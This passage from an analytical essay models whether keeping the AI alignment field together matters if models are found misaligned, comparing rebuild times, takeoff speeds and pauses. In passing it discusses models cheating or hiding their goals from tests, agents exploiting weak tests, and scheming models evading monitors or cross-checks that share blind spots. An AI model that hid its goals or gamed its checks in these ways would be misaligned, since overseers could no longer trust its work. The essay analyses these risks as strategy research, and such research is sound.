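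The third option alarms him, and he would accept it only temporarily, after looking for alternatives such as slowing AI development. The available options would depend on the reversal. If models had been cheating openly, researchers could probably keep using them under close supervision. If models had hidden their goals from every test, the third option might be the only one left, and it would mostly produce the kinds of work in the top half of the table.

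### Three replies

Developers could give the work to an older model that they trusted more. Chen and colleagues tested something similar by using Claude Sonnet 5 to train an early version of the slightly stronger Claude Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours, the early version reached 65% on an automated alignment audit, compared with 72% for the released model after Anthropic's full alignment training. But Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 scored 156 and 158 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a gap equal to about seven weeks of recent progress on the index, whereas a trusted model might be a year or more behind the one that caused the alarm. An older model is also not necessarily safe, as the discovery about Opus 4.6 showed.

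Another reply is that researchers could cross-check the agents' work by giving the same question to models from different companies, planting errors to see whether the agents report them, and repeating important experiments. In the discussion with Hubinger, one participant argued that a model would then have to reason at length to avoid getting caught, and that monitors could find this reasoning.

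Cross-checks are weaker if the checkers share blind spots. Chen and colleagues used Opus 4.8 both to do the research and to check it for cheating. They flagged 2.4% of 1,601 attempts, but this kind of check would miss any cheating the model could not recognise.

Reassuring studies can be much weaker evidence if they might all share the same flaw. Suppose people think a model is equally likely to be scheming or not, and ten independent studies all give reassuring results. If each study would always be reassuring when the model is not scheming, and half the time when it is, the probability of scheming falls to about 0.1%. But if there is a 10% chance that all ten rely on the same false assumption and would have been reassuring either way, the probability is about 9%. Using models from different companies to run the studies would help, but these models learn from much of the same text and their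 developers use similar methods.

The strongest reply is that people could restrict agents to tasks with answers they can check, which is partly why Chen and colleagues kept to such tasks. But they point out that a new failure has no test, so agents have no test result to improve. Some failures may also appear only in tasks that take days, which would make each attempt slow. Alignment could then fall behind capabilities, which the same agents would also be speeding up.

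### Who would judge the results?

Someone would have to write the missing tests. Wen and colleagues expect this to become the main bottleneck, because agents exploit any weakness in a test. In the August study, people read about 25 examples and 25 model answers for each test before accepting it. Many machine-learning engineers could learn to do that, but deciding what a new test should measure requires someone who understands the failure.

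Open-ended work needs more expert time. For $3 million, a funder could pay for 1,000 runs at the budget Kirgis and colleagues allowed. If a specialist took two days to judge each resulting paper, 40 specialists working full-time would need ten weeks. AI reviewers could perhaps discard the worst papers first. But they never recommended acceptance in the agents' own reviews, and since both papers in the study were poor, Kirgis and colleagues could not tell whether the reviewers would recognise a good one.

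The people who graded those two papers were qualified because they had spent months on the same questions. After a reversal, nobody would have that experience with the new failure, and the closest substitutes would be people who had worked on similar problems. In a partial dispersal, some of those people would still work at the AI companies and would be judging their own employers' models.

Otherwise the judges would have to come from among former researchers. A funder could pay a few dozen of them to spend several weeks a year reviewing agents' work and doing some research of their own, since judgement fades without practice. Bowkis and colleagues propose an experiment that would show how many specialists the world needs. Researchers would pick tasks that only specialists can judge, then test how well other people judge them with different kinds of AI help. If the help worked, a dispersed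 field could draw on thousands of machine-learning researchers. The experiment would have to be run while there are still specialists to mark the answers.

If former researchers came back within one to six months and AI agents did the remaining work, the dispersed field in the hypothetical timeline would need 19 to 24 months to rebuild and would finish before the point of no return. This assumes the returning researchers could work at companies that already had models and chips. Training new people to the same standard would take longer than the warning period.

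## Under which takeoff assumptions would rebuilding come too late?

The 18-month rebuild time in the invented timeline was an assumption. Readers can check and change an estimate calculated from the field's size and growth rate.

Allowing for a dispersed field's longer recognition lag, keeping the field together changes the outcome only if

standing field's lag + solution time ≤ warning time < dispersed field's lag + rebuild time + solution time.

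Either both fields fail or both succeed outside the band between the two sums. The band's width is the rebuild time plus the difference between the lags. A longer solution time moves the band later but doesn't widen it.

### A field that keeps one fifth of its people

Suppose the field has 600 people, as in McAleese's 2025 estimate, and keeps 120 of them. To recover, it must grow fivefold, which takes 2.3 doublings, so

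rebuild time = 2.3 × doubling time.

The example uses four speeds:

- **Historical growth.** At the 21% a year that McAleese fitted, the field doubles every 44 months and needs 101 months to rebuild.
- **Doubling every year.** Rebuilding takes 28 months. The UK AI Security Institute's technical staff grew slightly faster than this in early 2024, but it could hire from an existing field.
- **Doubling every six months.** Rebuilding takes 14 months. In the earlier mentoring example, a field grew this fast in its first year only when each mentor took four fellows instead of two.
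- **Reassigning company staff.** Rebuilding takes three months, about as long as Anthropic's slower teams spent on security work in 2026. This assumes that the companies already employ people who could do alignment research.

The recognition lag is two months for the standing field, about as long as OpenAI took in 2026, and four months for the dispersed field. The four months and the 12-month solution time are both guesses. The standing field then needs 14 months in total, and the dispersed field needs 16 months plus its rebuild time.

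| Field | Total needed | 6-month warning | 1-year warning | 2-year warning | 5-year warning | 10-year warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing | 14 months | Late | Late | In time | In time | In time |
| Dispersed, company staff reassigned | 19 months | Late | Late | In time | In time | In time |
| Dispersed, doubles every six months | 30 months | Late | Late | Late | In time | In time |
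| Dispersed, doubles every year | 44 months | Late | Late | Late | In time | In time |
| Dispersed, historical growth | 117 months | Late | Late | Late | Late | In time |

In this example, keeping the field together makes no difference if the warning is a year or less. With a two-year warning, the standing field succeeds and three of the four dispersed fields fail. With five years, only the dispersed field growing at its historical rate finishes too late.

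### Which takeoffs fall in the band?

In a worked example from AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, AI goes from fully automating coding to dominating top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks in 18 months. If the reversal came at the start of that period, the standing field would finish four months early, while all four dispersed fields would finish late, the fastest by one month.

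The 18 months are only an example, and the modellers are very unsure of takeoff speed. Eli Lifland forecast a 30% chance that AI would go from automated coding to superintelligence in under a year, and a 60% chance that it would do so in under three. Spreading the 30-point difference evenly over the two years between gives 1.25 percentage points a month. If a reversal came just as AI took over coding, and superintelligence were the point of no return, even the standing field would have about a 33% chance of being too late. There would be a 20% chance that the warning was long enough for the standing field but too short for one that doubled every six months. The corresponding chance for a field that relied on reassigned staff would be 6%.

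A dispersed field has more time to rebuild if the reversal comes earlier. Under Tom Davidson's median numbers, three to four years remain when AI can do a fifth of cognitive work. That would be enough for a field that doubles every six months, about enough for one that doubles every year, and far too little at historical growth rates. Once AI can do all cognitive work, too little time remains even for a field that was never dispersed.

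Money would not help much in the fastest cases. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* describes a future in which AI research is automated soon. The AI safety community would be fairly rich from its investments in AI companies, but it probably could not spend most of its money effectively before then. It would also have little time to put AI researchers to work before superintelligence arrived.

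So if the warning lasted more than about one year but less than two and a half to four years, a standing field would have had enough time, but rebuilding would come too late. That range covers moderately fast takeoffs with a late reversal, and somewhat faster progress with an early reversal.

### Changing the inputs

The result depends heavily on how many people leave. This table gives the total time for the dispersed field, with the same lag and solution time as before.

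| Share of people kept | Historical growth | Doubles every year | Doubles every six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 30 months | 20 months | 18 months |
| 50% | 60 months | 28 months | 22 months |
| 20% | 117 months | 44 months | 30 months |
| 5% | 205 months | 68 months | 42 months |

A field that lost half its people and then doubled every year would need 28 months, twice as long as the standing field. Fast growth makes large losses easier to recover from, but if only 5% had stayed, an emergency programme would have to double every six months for two years. It probably could not, because its mentors would run out of time.

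The recognition lag matters most when the rebuild is quick. A dispersed field that reassigned company staff would need 27 months instead of 19 if it took a year, rather than four months, to recognise the reversal. Most of its disadvantage would then come from noticing late.

Solution time is the least certain input, because nobody has faced the problem yet. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, by the economist Li Gan (2026), comes closest to modelling it. Gan considers one AI company that divides its computing power among customers, research on stronger models and safety research. Safety research builds up knowledge that lowers the hazard, the monthly chance of permanently losing control of AI. Gan asks what it would take to cap the hazard at about 1% a month.

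Without any safety knowledge, the final model in Gan's scenario would have a hazard about 57 times the ceiling, so the company would need enough knowledge to halve that hazard about 5.8 times. If it put all its computing power into safety, each halving would take 2.9 months, and meeting the ceiling would take at least 17 months. Gan fitted these numbers to the AI Futures Project's judgements, and he stresses that nobody has measured how productive safety research is in these terms.

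If the solution took 17 months instead of 12, the standing field would need 19 months and would finish after an 18-month takeoff had ended. Some reversals could be fixed much faster, though. Anthropic thinks existing training methods can probably fix the failures of 2026. If the solution took three months, the standing field would need only five, while a dispersed field that doubled every six months would need 21. Keeping the field together would then matter even with a six-month warning. The longer the solution takes, the slower the takeoffs in which dispersal matters.

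### Adding a pause

The AI Futures Project estimates that if the United States halted AI development, China would take about a year to catch up, so American regulation alone could add about a year of extra time at most. An international agreement could add years, possibly decades.

A one-year pause would extend an 18-month warning to 30 months. A field rebuilt by reassigning company staff would then be ready 11 months early, and one rebuilt by doubling every six months would be ready just in time. So a pause can make up for dispersal. But if takeoff lasted six months, the pause would extend the warning to only 18 months, which is enough for a field that had been kept together but not for a rebuilt one. Neither would be ready in time without the pause. In very fast takeoffs, a pause therefore makes it more important to have kept the field together.

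A slowdown lengthens the warning only if it happens after the first evidence of a reversal. The AI Futures Project notes that holding a company's research to a fixed share of its computing power would add most of the extra time while AI was still relatively weak. Some of that time might come before a reversal, so it would not lengthen the warning. The group also suggests letting companies use only models at least nine months old for AI research. That would slow the later stages more, when a reversal is more likely to have happened.

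Gan's method for using extra time, which he calls learn-then-replay, depends on researchers being ready at the start. A company first puts all its computing power into safety research, then follows its normal development path some months late. Its supply of chips quadruples each year, so if it starts that path a year late, it can repeat it with an eighth of its chips instead of half and use many of the others for more safety research. In the least favourable case where this method still keeps the hazard under the ceiling and the delay within a year, the chance of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 75% at full speed. But most of the early learning would happen when a dispersed field was smallest. Such a field could get around this only by having AI agents do the work or by starting the pause later, and Gan points out that a late pause cannot undo an earlier breach of the ceiling.

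A pause also leaves some danger in place. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which uses the same takeoff model, safety research can continue while research on stronger models stops, but people keep using the existing models, and the danger from them builds up every month. A dispersed field would need a longer pause, which would expose people to this danger for longer.

### Research done during the rebuild

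The calculation so far leaves out the research that a partly rebuilt field can do. Including that research changes the results more than addressing any other objection does.

If the remedy would take the full field 12 months, and a fifth of the people work at a fifth of the speed, the 120 people who remained could finish in 60 months without hiring anyone, or 64 months including the recognition lag. The table gives a much longer time, 117 months, for a field growing at its historical rate because the simple calculation assumes that the 120 people and their recruits do no research for eight years.

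The next table assumes that research starts as soon as the dispersed field recognises the reversal, and that reassigned staff arrive evenly over three months. The last column shows the chance of a catastrophe between the first evidence and the remedy being ready, assuming a constant hazard of 1% a month. This chance is 1 − e^(−0.01 × months). The AI Futures Project used 1% a month as an example of a limit for each company.

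| Field | Total if research waits | Total if research starts at once | Chance of catastrophe before the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing | 14 months | 14 months | 13% |
| Dispersed, company staff reassigned | 19 months | 17 months | 16% |
| Dispersed, doubles every six months | 30 months | 23 months | 21% |
| Dispersed, doubles every year | 44 months | 30 months | 26% |
| Dispersed, historical growth | 117 months | 46 months | 37% |

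The range of warning times that only a standing field could use is now narrower. A two-year warning is enough for a dispersed field that doubles every six months, and an 18-month warning is enough for one that reassigns company staff. On Lifland's forecast, the chance of a warning in that range falls from 20% to 11% if the dispersed field doubles every six months. Growing beyond its former size would save that field only about another month.

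The last column shows a limitation in the opposite direction. The inequality treats the point of no return as a single date, so a field that finishes a day early does as well as one that finishes years early. If the danger builds up gradually, every month of delay adds risk, even when the warning is long. Catastrophe would be twice as likely to come before a remedy with a field that doubled every year as with the standing field.

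Research may also be harder to divide among people than the calculation assumes. If half of the 12 months were steps that must happen one after another, such as long training runs, the 120 people would need 36 months instead of 60. A small field would lose less time, but a field that started late could not catch up by hiring more people. In a 2022 model of how funders should time their spending, Cook and Corlouer considered the possibility that, as research accumulates, progress comes to depend on a few problems that only a few people can solve. Keeping those people in the field would then matter more than keeping a larger number of others.

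### Would the companies keep enough people?

The alignment staff that AI companies need for their own products would probably stay through a dispersal. That supports using one fifth, or perhaps more, as the share kept. It also makes quick reassignment more plausible, because reassigned engineers need direction and the remaining staff could provide it.

But even the companies' present teams may not be enough. Fortune (2026) reported that Evan Hubinger said Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and thought it was not clearly on track to get one. He also put the chance of AI killing everyone within the next decade above 10%. A team reduced to the work customers notice would be further from having a plan.

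Companies also might not share what they learned with their rivals, and 120 people divided among four companies would not work as one group of 120. Publishing research would reduce this problem. The AI Futures Project suggests requiring companies to spend at least 25% of their computing power on safety research and to publish nearly all the code and results. The rule is mainly meant to stop companies from passing off other research as safety work, but it would also leave a record that others could use to rebuild.

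### People or chips?

A rebuilt field of 600 people would be less experienced than the old one. If it needed 18 months for the remedy instead of 12, all the dispersed totals in the first table would rise by six months.

Gan's model does not include researchers. Safety knowledge grows with the share of computing power that a company gives to safety research. In a companion paper, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), that share is normally 5%. Moving chips from customers to safety research, and moving more of them early on, cuts the modeled chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%. If chips are the limit, a company could expand its safety research in days, and the dispersal of its researchers would matter little.

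His numbers can also be used to work out what happens if people do matter. Safety research must be at least 57% as productive as he assumes to keep the hazard under the ceiling while delaying development by no more than a year. If productivity fell in proportion to the number of researchers, a field at one fifth of its size would reach only 20% of the productivity he assumes. Even if productivity fell only with the square root of that number, the field would reach 45%. In either case, the company could not keep its promises on both hazard and delay until the field had grown, though AI agents could fill some of the gap.

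### What if the field knows the wrong things?

A standing field might have spent years on problems that turn out not to matter. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, the philosopher Toby Ord calls this nearsightedness. The further away a threat is, the harder it is to predict what form it will take, so work done closer to it can be better targeted. He argues that, other things being equal, the same work is worth more if done later. Some current alignment research would probably prove useless after a surprising reversal.

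Suppose the standing field needed six months to retrain, while newcomers to the dispersed field learned about the new problem from the start. The standing field would need 20 months, and a dispersed field that doubled every six months and did research while rebuilding would need 23. This would cut the advantage of keeping the field together from nine months to three.

This is close to the worst case for the standing field, because it assumes that nobody could do useful research while retraining. The dispersed field's teachers would come from the old field, so they would have to retrain too. Retraining could be quick if the new problem resembled the old one, as it did for the coronavirus researchers.

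Ord weighs nearsightedness against considerations such as course setting, growth and self-improvement, which can make earlier work more valuable. Training a successor and building a test suite are work of this kind, since each helps only if it is done early enough for someone to benefit. The case for a standing field depends more on such work than on whether the field's current research answers the right questions.

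### Results from before the reversal

Papers and code remain when their authors disperse, so a reversal would not send the field back to the beginning. But a rebuilt field and a standing one would both have everything published before the dispersal, and only the standing field would also have what it learned afterwards.

If the dispersal happened two years before the reversal, the standing field would have done 24 months of work in that time and the fifth that remained about five, a difference of 19 months. That extra work would save the standing field about two months if a tenth of it applied to the new problem, and about six if a third did. The tables leave out this saving, so they understate the value of keeping the field together.

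*Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research* discusses an opposing view, that most of the relevant safety work will happen at "crunch time" and today's work is marginal. It grants that this has some logic, because AI may come to do most alignment research, but suggests that the view may partly reflect a lack of ideas. Suppose people produce 100 units of research before the crunch and AI systems produce 10,000 during it. In an additive model, losing four fifths of the human work reduces the total by less than 1%. In a multiplicative model, where human ideas multiply what the AI systems can do, losing four fifths of those ideas could reduce the total by four fifths. The real relationship is probably in between, and closer to multiplicative where people choose the experiments that agents run.

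Waiting for a clear alarm would also be a mistake in the model from *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022), which calculates how a funder should spread its spending on research and on influence over AI development. In one version, the funder learns from a "fire alarm" when human-level AI will arrive. Spending 10% of its money in a final six months made the model's measure of success 36% higher than with no alarm, and spending 20% over a final year made it 56% higher. But the prospect of an alarm also raised the amount the funder should spend beforehand. The calculation rests on the modellers' guesses, and the alarm signals that AI is close rather than that alignment is hard. The result is still evidence against the idea that a good alarm makes early work unnecessary.

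Cook and Corlouer also let research lose value over time as AI methods change. If it lost value quickly, a standing field's past results would be worth less, but the dispersed field would suffer too, because its old papers would go out of date and few people would be writing new ones.

### The cost of staying

The inequality omits the useful work that people do elsewhere after leaving alignment research. If 480 people stayed in the field and no reversal came, the world would lose 480 person-years of work on other problems each year. Employing them at $300,000 each would cost $144 million a year.

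The benefit of keeping the field together depends on two probabilities. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a reversal, and an 11% chance that the warning would then be long enough for the standing field but too short for a dispersed one. Keeping the field together would change the outcome in about 1.1% of cases. Someone who thinks the reversal would end in human extinction would consider that well worth the money. Someone who puts the chance of a reversal at 0.1%, and keeps the 11% figure, would get about one case in 9,000 and could reasonably prefer to work on bioterrorism.

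The people who left might also affect the other terms in the inequality. Those who moved to testing and monitoring would shorten the recognition lag. Those who worked on ways to verify an international pause could add years to the warning time, which is more than avoiding a one- or two-year rebuild would save. But those who joined teams building more capable models would, if anything, shorten the warning time.

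People can plan for more than one kind of takeoff. In *Broad Timelines*, Ord argues that deep uncertainty about when AI will transform the world should affect how people plan their work together, as a portfolio. Some people could prepare remedies for a takeoff too fast for any rebuild, while others maintain the skills and test suites that a field would need to grow quickly in a slower one. The 120 people in the example could do some of both, but some of them would have to be able to teach the next 480.
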